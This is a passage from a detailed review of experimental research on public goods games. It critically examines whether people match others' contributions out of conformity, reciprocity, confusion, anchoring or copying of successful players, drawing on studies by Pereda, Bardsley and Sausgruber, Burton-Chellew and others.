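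| C | From the experiment | 11% | 86% of runs split between all and nothing | 81% of runs centred on middling amounts |
| D | All amounts equally likely | 11% | 82% of runs split very sharply | Nearly identical runs |

Version C with 100 players most resembled the experiment. Pereda concluded that people in these games may prefer imitating others and converging with them over maximising profit, and that the model helps explain how groups achieve cooperation.

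### What the herd model explains

The average contribution in the model comes from its starting point. With the weights taken from the experiment, the average first contribution is 4.54 points. If a group of 100 averages M points in one round, the expected average in the next is

(100M + 4.54)/101.

When M is 4.54, the expected average in the next round is also 4.54. Averaged over many runs, the group therefore contributes 4.54 points in every round. If one run happens to reach an average of 6, the expected average in the next round is 5.99, so the group stays near its new level but has no tendency to go higher.

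Individual runs differ because players choose at random, so when a simulated group of 100 becomes unusually cooperative, this is due to chance. By the formula, a group of 100 typically ends 14 rounds about 1 point above or below 4.54, and a group of 1,000 about 0.3 points above or below. This explains why Pereda found varied results in small populations and uniform results in large ones.

Other players copy the fixed players, who copy nobody, so contributions of 0 and 10 gradually replace the amounts in between. In version C, about 30% of players choose one of these extremes in the first round, and the formula implies that about 82% do so by the fourteenth. The expected average hardly moves, because the 5% who always give everything and the 6% who always give nothing contribute an average of 4.55 points, almost the same as the starting belief.

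The model therefore shows how copying could preserve the level of cooperation people brought with them, and how a few stubborn players could divide a group. It does not explain why people start by contributing around half their endowment. It also does not explain why contributions fell later in the experiment, since nothing in the model pushes them down.

The model's resemblance to the experiment is also less impressive than it looks, because Pereda took the starting belief and the shares of fixed players from the data the model is meant to explain. A player counted as fixed if they gave everything, or nothing, in more than 80% of rounds. Some of these players may have settled at an extreme in response to the histogram, but in the model they ignore it. Pereda also compared the model's results with the experiment mainly by their general pattern, and did not fit a rival model, such as one where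 players learn from their earnings or respond only to the most generous member.

The model produces too few players who consistently give a lot. In the two groups that saw only the histogram, 21% and 15% of players gave at least 8 points in every round. A simulated player who copies at random would almost never do this 14 times in a row, so in the model almost nobody does it except the 5% who always give everything. The correlation tests are less of a problem for the model, because someone who drew a contribution at random from each day's histogram would follow the group closely on average, but their own contributions would vary so much that a test might find no connection.

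Pereda's main explanation for the difference between 100 and 1,000 players is that a larger group gives each player a better sample. This fits the versions without fixed players, but not version C. The published formula predicts that 5% and 6% of fixed players should split a population of 1,000 about as strongly as one of 100, because group size affects only the role of chance. In Pereda's simulations, populations of 1,000 split much less, which the formula does not explain.

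Pereda acknowledges that the model's results for 1,000 players do not match the experiment, and suggests that people may be unable to keep track of such a large group, citing the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate that people can maintain about 150 stable relationships. A simpler problem with the comparison is that the 1,000 real players saw only the average contribution, whereas the simulated players saw the whole histogram. The experiment is therefore not evidence for or against the model at that size. Testing the model would require showing a histogram to 1,000 real players.

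## Whether people match contributions out of conformity, reciprocity or confusion

When a groupmate contributes, the other players learn what somebody has chosen to do, and they also earn money from it. Conformists respond to the choice and reciprocators to the benefit, so either motive could explain why people follow their groupmates. An experimenter can separate the two by showing players the contributions of people outside their group, which do not affect earnings within it. Conformists should respond to these contributions too, while reciprocators should ignore them because the outsiders have done nothing for the group.

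### A second group that cannot affect earnings

Bardsley and Sausgruber (2005) used this idea in *Conformism and reciprocity in public good provision*, and their working paper, *Social Interaction Effects in the Laboratory and Society*, describes the experiment in more detail. They thought economists had been too quick to explain matching by reciprocity. For example, people seem to give more to charity when others do, although donors to famine relief abroad gain nothing from one another's gifts. Earlier experiments had found little conformity, but Bardsley and Sausgruber argued that these had told participants too little about what was normal, since one had revealed only one other person's choice.

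In an experiment in Amsterdam, 156 participants played in groups of six, with 10 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.5. Five members contributed first, and the sixth chose after seeing what they had given. Half of the participants also saw the six contributions of another group that had already played.

The experimenters needed every participant to face combinations that seldom arise, such as a generous group next to an ungenerous one. To avoid deceiving anyone, they told participants in advance that 12 of the 13 situations were invented and that only the other, a real game, would determine their earnings. Participants didn't know which situation was real, so they had a reason to take each one seriously.

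In four of the invented situations, the participant chose last. The groupmates had given an average of about 1 or about 9 tokens, and the members of the other group had given similarly low or high amounts. The table shows the average contributions of participants who saw both groups.

| | Other group gave little | Other group gave a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Own group gave little | 2.45 | 2.77 |
| Own group gave a lot | 3.97 | 4.83 |

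Generosity in the other group raised contributions by 0.32 tokens in the first row and 0.86 in the second, an average of 0.59. Generosity in people's own group raised them by 1.52 tokens in the first column and 2.06 in the second, an average of 1.79. If people conform to both groups equally, conformity accounts for 0.59 of those 1.79 tokens, or about one third, which is the share Bardsley and Sausgruber report in the published article.

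The statistical evidence is not strong. If reciprocity were the only cause of matching, the gap between 4.83 and 2.45 should equal the gap between 3.97 and 2.77, because the behaviour of participants' own group changes by about the same amount in both comparisons. The gaps were 2.38 and 1.20, a difference only just significant (p = 0.049). In a regression that used more of the data, the other group's influence was not significant (p = 0.10). When participants' own group was generous apart from one free rider, the effect was reversed, and those who also saw an ungenerous other group contributed more than those who saw no other group.

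Bardsley and Sausgruber also warn that the remaining two thirds of the matching may not be reciprocity. People tend to conform to those who resemble them, and group membership was almost all that these anonymous participants knew about one another. They may therefore have conformed more to their own group than to the other one. If so, conformity could explain more than a third of the matching, or even all of it.

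When their own group was generous, participants who saw no other group raised their contributions by about 2.5 tokens, compared with 1.8 among those who could also see another group. This is a hint of conformity, because the second group seems to have taken over some of the first group's influence, as it would if people judged what is normal from everyone they can see. Reciprocity doesn't explain why groupmates would matter less when outsiders are visible. But this comparison is between different people, and the extra numbers may have distracted those who saw both groups.

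Two other situations tested whether people respond to anything besides the average. In one, the groupmates gave 5, 10, 9, 5 and 9 tokens, and in the other they gave 10, 0, 9, 10 and 9. Both sets have a mean of 7.6 and a median of 9, and people's contributions did not differ significantly between the two situations, even though the second group contained a free rider. This conflicts with the experiment by Wang and colleagues in which people contributed less when their groupmates' contributions had the same average but were more spread out. Participants in that experiment also judged contributions less socially appropriate the further they were from the mean, whether above or below it. This would be expected if people conform to avoid disapproval, but the judgements did not significantly explain the effect of the spread on contributions.

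Fear of standing out may not make people more generous either. In some of the situations where they chose first, participants in Amsterdam learned that another group would see their contributions. Bardsley and Sausgruber expected this to raise contributions, but the average fell slightly, from 5.2 tokens to 4.9 (p = 0.02). They suggest that people would rather look like free riders than suckers.

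### Removing one motive at a time

People can match their groupmates' contributions without conforming or reciprocating. Some dislike earning more or less than others (inequality aversion), and matching contributions equalises earnings. Others may misunderstand the game, or drift toward a number they have just seen (anchoring). In a 2018 experiment in Prague, researchers tried to measure all of these.

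The 191 students played in groups of four, with 10 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.75. They filled in a contribution table for each of four versions of the game. In the ordinary version, groupmates chose their own contributions. In the second, the experimenters replaced these with the contributions of three people from outside the group, so groupmates deserved no credit. In the third, a computer chose the groupmates' contributions at random, so they did not reflect anyone's behaviour but still affected everyone's earnings. In the fourth, the averages in the table came from random numbers unrelated to the groupmates' contributions.

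| Source of the averages in the table | Possible reasons to follow them | Extra tokens given per token in the average | Conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groupmates' own choices | Reciprocity, conformity, inequality aversion, confusion and anchoring | 0.495 | 57.6% |
| Outsiders' choices, applied to groupmates | Conformity, inequality aversion, confusion and anchoring | 0.492 | 56.0% |
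| Random contributions by groupmates | Inequality aversion, confusion and anchoring | 0.440 | 52.9% |
| Unrelated random numbers | Confusion and anchoring | 0.322 | 40.8% |

Subtracting each slope from the one above it gives the effect of the motive that the experimenters removed. Reciprocity accounted for less than 1% of the matching in the ordinary version, conformity for about a tenth, and inequality aversion for almost a quarter. The remaining two thirds was confusion and anchoring, which the experiment could not separate. The conformity effect was uncertain (p = 0.08) and may include some of a general kind of reciprocity, where people reward generosity even if they have not benefited from it.

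These shares are correct only if removing one motive leaves the strength of the others unchanged, which may not be true. A student might match groupmates out of reciprocity, but follow any number on the screen when there is no reason to reciprocate. Removing reciprocity would then not change the student's matching, and the calculation would attribute all of it to anchoring. Because the experimenters removed reciprocity first and never removed confusion and anchoring, such overlaps would make the estimate for reciprocity too low and the estimate for confusion and anchoring too high.

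Students who filled in the fourth version's table before the other three responded to the random numbers even more strongly, with a slope of 0.473, which suggests that the response did not arise because students failed to notice that this version was different. The experimenters then recruited 120 more students, gave them clearer instructions and a quiz, and had each fill in only one table. The slope was 0.475 for groupmates' own choices and 0.282 for unrelated numbers, so confusion and anchoring would account for 59% of the matching. Among students with perfect quiz scores, the share was 45%, so better understanding reduces it but does not eliminate most of it.

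Conformity had little effect on how much the students gave. Average contributions in the second and third versions were almost identical when the others gave 3 tokens or fewer. Above that, students gave slightly more when the numbers came from people, but the gap was only about half a token even when the others gave all 10. The same students had contributed an average of 6.1 tokens before they saw any table.

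### Why the two estimates differ

Conformity explains about a third of the matching in Amsterdam but only a tenth in Prague. The gap is smaller if one compares the responses themselves. In Amsterdam, the other group's average varied by about 8.25 tokens, so a response of 0.59 tokens is about 0.07 tokens for each token of variation in that average.

| | Amsterdam | Prague |
|---|---|---|
| Response to groupmates, per token | 0.22 | 0.50 |
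| Response attributed to conformity, per token | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Conformity's share of the response to groupmates | About one third | About one tenth |

The two experiments found similar amounts of conformity, but people in Prague followed their groupmates more than twice as closely as people in Amsterdam did, probably partly because contributing a token cost them a net 0.25 tokens, compared with 0.5 in Amsterdam. People in Prague also filled in a table of rising averages, which may have encouraged rising answers, whereas people in Amsterdam reacted to one situation at a time.

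The Prague experimenters argue that the Amsterdam estimate is too low. The first five members of a group had supposedly seen the other group's contributions before choosing their own. If those five gave little after seeing a generous group, the sixth member might assume they had a good reason and follow them instead of the other group. But the Amsterdam estimate could also be too high, because people who respond to meaningless numbers may respond to another group's contributions for the same reason. Bardsley and Sausgruber did not include random numbers for comparison.

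The Prague students responded to groupmates' and outsiders' choices with nearly identical slopes, which suggests that they did not conform more to their own group. However, the groups in both experiments were only labels, and people may conform more to colleagues or neighbours.

### Reciprocity against conformity

Romano and Balliet (2017), in *Reciprocity Outperforms Conformity to Promote Cooperation*, tested people in a situation where conforming and reciprocating required opposite choices. They recruited 704 Americans online for a two-player game. Each player had 100 lottery tickets and could give any number to a partner, who received double. To create some team spirit, the experimenters first had participants join five supposed teammates in ranking equipment for surviving a crash on the moon. Participants then saw how many tickets each teammate had given to the partner, who was not on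 the team, and how many the partner had given to each teammate. The experimenters had invented all of these decisions. The table shows how many tickets participants then gave.

| | Team had given the partner little | Team had given the partner a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Partner had given the team little | 24.6 | 13.4 |
| Partner had given the team a lot | 34.6 | 69.8 |

When the team and the partner had behaved differently, the partner's behaviour influenced participants more. They gave 34.6 tickets to a generous partner whom the team had treated badly, but only 13.4 to an ungenerous partner whom the team had treated well.

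Simple conformity cannot explain the first row, where a generous team reduced participants' gifts to an ungenerous partner from 24.6 tickets to 13.4. Participants may have used the team's behaviour to judge the partner, since keeping everything is harder to excuse when others have been generous. The team's influence in this experiment therefore does not measure conformity alone.

In a second study with 701 people, Romano and Balliet hid the partner's behaviour from half of the participants. These participants gave 55.0 tickets if their team had been generous and 22.3 if it had not. But they also expected more from the partner when the team had been generous, so at least part of this apparent conformity came from guessing what the partner would do. A third study, with 699 people, made one teammate prestigious by ranking that person first in the survival exercise. The partner's behaviour still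 mattered more than the team's, though the difference was small. Participants gave 32.5 tickets to a generous partner whom the team had treated badly and 26.6 to an ungenerous partner whom it had treated well.

In the second and third studies, participants who cared what their teammates thought of them tended to follow the team instead of the partner. Romano and Balliet count this as evidence for reciprocity, because a good reputation can bring favours later. But following a group out of concern for its opinion is also what Deutsch and Gerard meant by normative influence, so the result does not support one theory over the other. Telling participants that their teammates would not see their choice made no significant difference.

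Reciprocity looks much stronger here than in Prague partly because the researchers define it differently. Romano and Balliet include any tendency to give more to a partner who is likely to give more, even if the giver only wants both players to earn the same. The Prague experimenters would call that motive inequality aversion. The games also differ in that a player with a single partner can reward or punish that partner directly, whereas a contribution to a public good benefits contributors and free riders alike.

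### Games against computers

Houser and Kurzban's *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* distinguishes two kinds of explanation for cooperation. Players may have social motives such as altruism and reciprocity, or they may be confused, meaning they make mistakes or do not understand the incentives. One way to measure confusion is to replace groupmates with computers, which cannot benefit from a contribution or deserve one in return.

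Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, had 72 people fill in contribution tables for games with computers. These participants fell into the same types as people who play with humans, including conditional cooperators and free riders. Behaviour with computers correlated with behaviour with humans, and people who misunderstood the game cooperated more.

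The experimenters tested players' understanding by asking whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a single round depends on what the others contribute. It does not, but a player who thinks it does has a selfish reason to match the others. Many players seem to mistake the game for one in which contributing pays if enough others contribute too.

In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, Burton-Chellew and colleagues had 845 participants each fill in one table for playing with humans and one for playing with computers. They told participants that the computers would contribute at random and that nobody else would earn anything from the game.

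| With humans | With computers | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation | Conditional cooperation | 65% |
| Free riding | Free riding | 9% |
| Conditional cooperation | Free riding | 7% |
| Any other combination | | 19% |

Only 7% behaved as if they understood the game and matched others purely out of concern for them. On average, participants gave 6.0 tokens out of 20 to computers and 6.8 to humans. Of those who received a table already filled with zeros, 58% still changed it to match the computers, so participants were not just avoiding the effort of working out their answers.

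However, the classification understates how differently people treated humans and computers. Someone who gave computers half as much as humans would still count as a conditional cooperator in both games. Among participants who cooperated with humans, only 24% gave exactly the same 21 answers for computers.

Replacing human partners with computers may also not remove every social motive. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, people cooperated about as much with a computer as with a human, but less with a roulette wheel. They did not know how the computer would play and may have thought it could learn from their choices. In *Kindly Confused*, Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues (2021) found that social variables could predict who cooperated with computers. Some people may therefore cooperate out of habit in a game where cooperation serves no purpose. The unrelated random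 numbers used in Prague are less open to this objection because they did not represent the choices of any player, human or computer.

### Learning from one's own earnings

If players are confused at first, they should contribute less as they discover that contributing costs them money. This is hard to discover when earnings depend mostly on what others do. Burton-Chellew and West measured the difficulty with a quantity they call influence, the share of the possible variation in a player's earnings that is under the player's own control. For games with a marginal return m below 1 and groups of n players, it is

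(1 − m) / [(1 − m) + m(n − 1)].

Players can lose at most a fraction 1 − m of their endowment through their own contributions, and can gain at most m(n − 1) times their endowment from everyone else's.

| Group size | Marginal return | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 9% |

To test whether influence affects learning, Burton-Chellew and West had 216 people in Oxford play a public goods game without knowing that they were playing with others. Participants thought they were putting coins into a "black box" that returned an amount depending partly on chance. The apparent chance actually came from other people's contributions. In groups of three with a marginal return of 0.4, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. In the two versions with an influence of 11% or 12%, contributions ended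 slightly above 50%.

Since these players did not know anyone else was involved, neither conformity nor reciprocity can explain their behaviour. Trial and error alone can therefore produce the usual decline in contributions, at least in small groups with a low marginal return.

The 237 published games showed the same pattern. Contributions began at 49% on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. They fell faster in games where players had more influence, and influence predicted the speed of the decline better than several models of fairness and altruism. Players in the Spanish groups of 100 and 1,000 that saw only their average had almost the same influence, which may help explain why those groups behaved so similarly.

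A taste for conformity could explain part of this pattern. In a model where people incur a penalty that grows with the square of their difference from the group, contributions also fall more slowly when the marginal return is higher. But group size has no effect in that model, so the model, unlike learning, does not explain why contributions in the published games fell more slowly in larger groups even after allowing for the marginal return.

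Burton-Chellew and West also examined ten games with a marginal return above 1, where contributing everything is best for both the player and the group. Players began by contributing only 66% on average. Altruistic players and informed, self-interested players would both contribute 100%, so those who gave less were confused, spiteful or following a habit of giving a moderate amount.

The published games provide only averages, which cannot show whether all players learned from their earnings or some learned and the others followed those players. In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment, contributions fell even when players could not see their earnings. Contributions also fell over the 13 situations in Amsterdam, although participants could learn nothing about their real groupmates from invented groupmates. People may therefore become more self-interested simply by thinking about the game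 for longer.

*Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared a standard game with one that gave players very limited information. It concluded that simple learning could not produce the changes in contributions over time that people usually attribute to conditional cooperators, and that mistakes do not necessarily raise contributions.

### The dispute over confusion

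Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, repeated the 2016 experiment with more training. Participants had to answer every quiz question correctly before they could begin. The experimenters then asked them how much a player should contribute to earn the most if the other members contributed a total of 30 tokens. Only 2.5% of participants in the first experiment and 4% in the second answered incorrectly.

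With this training, participants contributed more to humans than to computers, and the mix of behavioural types differed significantly. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences are crucial in games with humans, and suggested that people who contribute to computers may mainly be following social norms.

In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied that 74% of participants in the second experiment still answered the 2016 comprehension question incorrectly. Someone can know that contributing nothing is best when the others' total is fixed at 30 tokens, but still believe that their own choice affects what the others give in the same round. Wang and colleagues had found no significant link between answers to the 2016 question and behaviour, but Strømland and colleagues pointed out that a sample of 72 was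 too small to rule one out. In an earlier study with 2,042 participants, about 40% answered a similar question incorrectly even after a quiz, and these participants behaved differently from the rest.

Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that the experiments had no comparison group with ordinary instructions and so could not show that training had reduced confusion. They also noted that participants still contributed substantial amounts to computers, and that the amount of confusion researchers find depends on whether they describe the game as giving or taking. Wang and colleagues answered both letters in *Reply to Strømland et al.* and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*, arguing that experimenters should try to minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

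Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, tested the effect of confusion by explaining to only some participants which strategies maximise individual and group income. If people contribute because they do not know that free riding pays, this explanation should reduce contributions. It had no significant effect on contribution tables, or on contributions and beliefs in a repeated game. This is the most direct evidence against the view that confusion about the best strategy explains cooperation, although people may learn less from an explanation than from losing their own money.

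Asking people whether they understood the task is less informative, because those who misread the payoffs will usually think they have understood them. In the experiments in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8% of participants said they had not fully understood the task, and leaving them out did not change the results.

These experiments suggest that social motives and confusion both contribute to matching. People are somewhat more generous to humans than to computers, particularly after training, so confusion is unlikely to explain all matching. But many people also match computers and even meaningless numbers, so filling in a rising contribution table does not show that someone is fair-minded or conformist.

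### Whether copying when unsure is conformity

Deutsch and Gerard's informational influence covers people who follow others because they are unsure what to do. Bardsley and Sausgruber drew on a similar idea, the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principle of "social proof", by which people judge what is correct from what others do, especially when a situation is unclear. Some of what economists call confusion could therefore be a form of conformity, depending on how the confused player reacts to different kinds of information.

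| Reason for matching | Groupmates' choices | Choices of a group that cannot affect earnings | Random contributions by computer groupmates | Unrelated random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Follows | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| Taste for conformity | Follows | Follows | Ignores | Ignores |
| Copying when unsure | Follows | Follows | Ignores | Ignores |
| Belief that matching pays | Follows | Ignores | Follows | Ignores |
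| Anchoring | Follows | Follows | Follows | Follows |

A player who wrongly believes that matching others' contributions will earn them more is responding sensibly to a game they have misunderstood. They are not copying anyone, and would respond the same way to contributions that no person had chosen. This mistake and anchoring are both alternatives to conformity as explanations for matching. A player who copies others when unsure is conforming, since they follow those choices because other people made them.

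This distinction also complicates the Prague results. Students who believed that matching pays had a reason to follow random contributions by their groupmates, but not unrelated numbers. The experimenters attributed the whole difference between those two versions to inequality aversion, but some of it may have come from confusion about the payoffs. Their estimate for conformity avoids this problem because random contributions and outsiders' choices affected earnings in the same way. That estimate covers both a taste for conformity and copying when unsure, which together explained only about a tenth of the matching.

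Experience should separate these two kinds of conformity. People who copy because they are unsure should stop once they learn from their own earnings that contributing costs them money, but people who like to conform should keep copying even then.

Copying when unsure could also affect how much a group contributes. While most players contribute, unsure players who follow the majority will do so too, which keeps some of them from discovering that free riding earns more. Once most of the group has discovered this, copying would lead the remaining contributors to stop sooner.

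## Whether players look for and copy common or successful choices

Players who are unsure how much to contribute may copy either the most common choice or the most successful one. If they mostly copy the common choice, conformity could help a generous group stay generous. But if they mostly copy the successful one, learning from others will reduce contributions even in a generous group, because whoever contributes least earns the most.

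### Telling the two kinds of copying apart

In most repeated games, the experimenter decides what players see after each round. To find out what players want to know, an experimenter can instead let them choose between seeing what others did and seeing how much others earned. The experimenter also needs to record what players do next, because they may not copy what they look up. A player may look up the majority's choice to predict what others will do and then free ride, and another may look at earnings out of curiosity and change nothing.

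Copying common choices and copying successful choices must also lead to different contributions for an experiment to tell them apart. When most of the group free rides, both lead to free riding, because it is the most common choice and also earns the most. Contributions usually fall over time, so later rounds often provide little evidence about which kind of copying people use.

Random variation can also look like conformity. Suppose a player's contributions vary by chance around 8 tokens. After giving 15, the player will usually give less, and after giving 2, the player will usually give more. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the group's average is also 8, the player will seem to be moving toward the group even while ignoring it.

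Resentment can look like copying success, because someone who resents being exploited may stop contributing after seeing that a free rider earned more. Grujić and Lenaerts found that players tended to copy higher-earning neighbours, but acknowledge that this could reflect an emotional reaction to unequal earnings. An experimenter can separate these motives by adding chance to the payoffs, so that contributors sometimes earn more than free riders. People who copy success should then sometimes start contributing when they see contributors earn more, while someone acting only out of resentment would have no reason to.

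### Experiments that showed players who was succeeding

In a 2017 experiment, researchers varied what players of public goods games could learn about one another. Social information never increased contributions and usually reduced them. Contributions were lowest when players could see how successful individuals had behaved, and the researchers attributed the decline to players preferring to copy these individuals rather than common behaviour. Fiala and Suetens's comparison of 71 studies also found lower contributions when players saw one another's earnings. Unlike the 2017 experiment, however, it found slightly higher contributions when players saw what each member had given.

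In 2021, researchers tested more directly whether players prefer to learn about common or successful behaviour, and which of the two they copy. They gave 489 participants standard instructions for a public goods game. Participants mainly wanted to learn about successful behaviour, and what they learned led them to contribute less. This happened even when they could observe a stable and fairly generous level of contributions, which is when conformity should have done most to keep contributions up. The researchers concluded that participants wanted to earn more money but did not understand at first how to do it.

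Burton-Chellew describes related evidence in PsyPost's *Does behavioral economics show people are altruistic or just confused?* (2015). The experiment compared three rules that players might follow from round to round:

- Repeat whatever change raised your own earnings, and reverse whatever lowered them.
- Do the same, but judge success by how much the other players earned.
- Contribute more when groupmates contribute more.

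The first rule helped explain players' decisions in all three versions of the game, including one in which they did not know they were playing with other people, while the second did not help in any version. The third was significant in the standard version, where players saw their own earnings and their groupmates' contributions, but not when they also received more information about groupmates' earnings or when they did not know they were playing with others.

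Burton-Chellew suggests that players in the standard game copy one another because they are uncertain, and copy less once the costs and benefits are clearer. Such conformity would fade as players learn which choices earn more. The evidence that copying decreases is weaker than it sounds, because a pattern can be statistically significant in one version of the game and not in another without the two versions differing significantly.

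### Grouping people by how they learn

If some people follow the majority and others follow success, groups of one kind should behave differently from groups of the other. Van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015), in *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, tested this at the University of Groningen. They first observed how 200 people, mostly students, gathered information in several games. A month later, they grouped 160 of them with similar learners.

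One of the games was a five-player social dilemma, presented as a choice between two crops. According to the formulas in van den Berg and colleagues' appendix, cooperating cost a player 20 points and gave 12 points to each of the five members, including the cooperator. This amounts to a public goods game with a marginal return of 0.6 in which players contribute everything or nothing. Each player's earnings also included a random amount with a standard deviation of 20 points, equal to the average gap between a defector and a cooperator in the same group.

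Before each decision after the first, players could pay 2 points to see up to four pieces of information from the previous round. Each piece was one groupmate's choice or one groupmate's earnings. A player could, for example, see the choices of all four groupmates, or both the choices and earnings of two. These two options made up 86.7% of requests. Van den Berg and colleagues called people who preferred the first option "frequency-based" learners and those who preferred the second "success-based" learners.

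Most people consistently preferred one type of information. Of the 145 who requested information at least once in each of the three games where players affected one another's earnings, 69 mainly looked at how common each choice was in all three games, and 23 mainly looked at how successful it was. How people divided their requests between the two types in the first part explained 45% of the variation in how they divided them a month later, even though they were now choosing between shares in two companies instead of two crops.

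For the second part, the researchers formed 16 frequency-based groups, 8 success-based groups and 8 mixed groups, which played the dilemma for 20 rounds. In the first round, before anyone had seen social information, 36.2% of frequency-based learners and 35.0% of success-based learners cooperated. Over the whole game, frequency-based groups cooperated significantly more (p = 0.013) and earned significantly more (p = 0.014) than success-based groups, with mixed groups in between.

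Only 23 people had looked mainly at success in all three games, so at least 17 of the 40 places in the success-based groups went to people with a less consistent record. This probably made the groups more alike and the difference in cooperation smaller. However, the researchers could not assign learning styles at random, and frequency-based learners may have differed from the others in ways that did not affect their first choice.

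### Why the frequency-based groups cooperated more

The way players responded to information does not support the idea that conformity protected cooperation in the frequency-based groups.

| What players had looked at | Players who had just cooperated | Players who had just defected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% cooperated again | 16% switched to cooperation |
| Four groupmates' choices | More likely to cooperate again if more groupmates had cooperated | 35% switched to cooperation, however many groupmates had cooperated |
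| Two groupmates' choices and earnings | More likely to defect if defectors had earned much more | More likely to cooperate if cooperators had earned much more |

Players who had just cooperated behaved somewhat like conformists. Those who had just defected did not, because they were as likely to start cooperating when none of their groupmates cooperated as when all four did. Van den Berg and colleagues stress that this pattern differs from the symmetrical S-shaped response in models of conformist transmission, and that the frequency-based groups did not become uniform. These groups settled at intermediate levels of cooperation.

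*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010) reported that players on a lattice responded differently to their neighbours' cooperation depending on their own last move. Later experimenters also found this pattern, known as "moody" conditional cooperation, on networks.

Of the defectors who looked at their groupmates' choices, 35% switched to cooperating, compared with 16% of those who looked at nothing. What they saw made no difference to whether they switched, so they may have looked because they were already thinking of switching. Some may have hoped to restart cooperation by setting an example. In both cases, cooperation would rise in frequency-based groups without anyone copying the majority.

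Van den Berg and colleagues found in a simulation that these responses could account for the gap between the groups. But the simulation assumed that success-based learners would switch only 1% of the time when they saw two people behaving as they did. A simulated frequency-based learner who had defected and saw four other defectors would switch about 35% of the time. Part of the simulated gap therefore comes from how often the two types switched when everyone they saw had behaved as they had.

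The evidence that people copy success is more convincing. Because earnings were partly random, some defectors saw cooperators who had earned more than them. These defectors responded as strongly as cooperators who saw successful defectors. Resentment of free riders cannot explain why a defector would start to cooperate. Copying success lowered cooperation in this game only because defection usually earned more.

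Copying of any kind also had limited influence on these groups, because players requested information before only 36% of their decisions. At the rates in the table's first row, a player who never requested information would end up cooperating in about 30% of rounds.

### Why people looked for different things

In Groningen, consistent frequency-based learners outnumbered consistent success-based learners by three to one, whereas participants in the 2021 experiment mainly wanted to learn from success. The two experiments offered different information. Groningen participants who looked at earnings saw two groupmates instead of four, and the random variation made those earnings less reliable. But in a standard public goods game, a single comparison correctly shows that the lower contributor earned more.

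People may also have looked at others' choices for reasons besides copying them. In a group that stays together for 20 rounds, what others did in the last round helps predict what they will do next, which is useful to conditional cooperators and to anyone who hopes to exploit them. So the Groningen requests do not show that most people wanted to behave like the majority, and the 2021 result does not show that people prefer successful examples whenever these are available.

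Molleman and Gächter (2018), in *Societal background influences social learning in cooperative decision making*, used nearly the same method with 320 students in China and 220 in the United Kingdom. The dilemma had the same payoffs as the first part of the Groningen experiment, but players joined new groups after every five rounds. The Chinese students were more interested in earnings than the British students were, although they reported stronger conformist values in a questionnaire. Molleman and Gächter had expected the Chinese students to follow the majority more, because earlier research had linked collectivist values, which put the group before the individual, to conformity.

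| In the social dilemma | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds in which students requested information | 55.1% | 38.6% |
| Share of the groupmates they looked up whose earnings they requested | 55.9% | 43.9% |

Multiplying the two rows gives a rough estimate of how often students looked at each kind of information. By this estimate, the Chinese students looked at choices alone about as often as the British did (24% of rounds compared with 22%), but looked at earnings much more often (31% compared with 17%). The second row therefore does not mean that Chinese students ignored common behaviour.

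Once they had the information, students in both countries used it in almost the same way. As in Groningen, those who had cooperated were more likely to continue if more groupmates cooperated, and those who had defected did not respond to the number of cooperators. Molleman and Gächter also checked whether students copied the majority disproportionately, which is a more direct test of conformist transmission than counting requests. Students did so in a coordination game, where matching the others raises one's earnings, but not in the social dilemma.

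Students who looked at earnings more often cooperated less (p = 0.003). But Molleman and Gächter found no systematic link between a group's cooperation and how its members learned. They think this was mainly because groups lasted only five rounds, compared with 20 in Groningen.

### Success, prestige and the group average

People might also copy prestigious individuals, whom others respect or defer to for their skill or knowledge. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2021), in *Social Learning Strategies and Cooperative Behaviour*, compared this tendency with conformity and payoff-biased copying in an online experiment. The 286 participants played six rounds in groups of four, with 10 points per round and a marginal return of 0.5. About half of the groups played an ordinary public goods game. In the others, nobody earned anything from a round unless the group contributed at least 10 points in total.

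Watson and colleagues let 129 participants see their group's average contribution, the contribution of its highest earner and the contribution of whoever had scored best on an earlier quiz about how social groups work. The other 157 participants saw no social information. The researchers compared eight statistical models, including every combination of the three influences. They gave each model a weight based on how well it should predict new data, and the weights add up to 1 apart from rounding.

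| Influences included in the model | Weight |
|---|---|
| Highest earner and quiz winner | 0.34 |
| Highest earner | 0.27 |
| None | 0.14 |
| Quiz winner | 0.14 |
| Group average, alone or with others (four models together) | 0.10 |

The weights slightly favour payoff-biased copying. The best model scored 1.7 points better than the one without copying, but the standard error of that difference was 3.3. Watson and colleagues describe the comparison as inconclusive and the influence of copying as small. Contributions stayed at around 6 points from the second round to the last, so there was little decline for payoff-biased copying to explain.

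Watson and colleagues define conformity as disproportionate copying of common behaviour, but participants saw only the average. The experiment is therefore evidence against copying the average, and provides little evidence about conformist transmission. The evidence for payoff-biased copying is ambiguous too. Without random payoffs, the lowest contributor in a round earns the most, so people who react to the least generous member would also seem to be copying the highest earner.

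The quiz winner may not have had much prestige either. Watson and colleagues mention another social dilemma experiment in which people were more likely to copy participants marked with stars for their performance in a quiz. Watson's doctoral thesis, *Social learning and cooperative behaviour*, covers several studies and ranks payoff-biased copying first, conformity second and prestige third, but concludes that all three mattered little compared with other influences.

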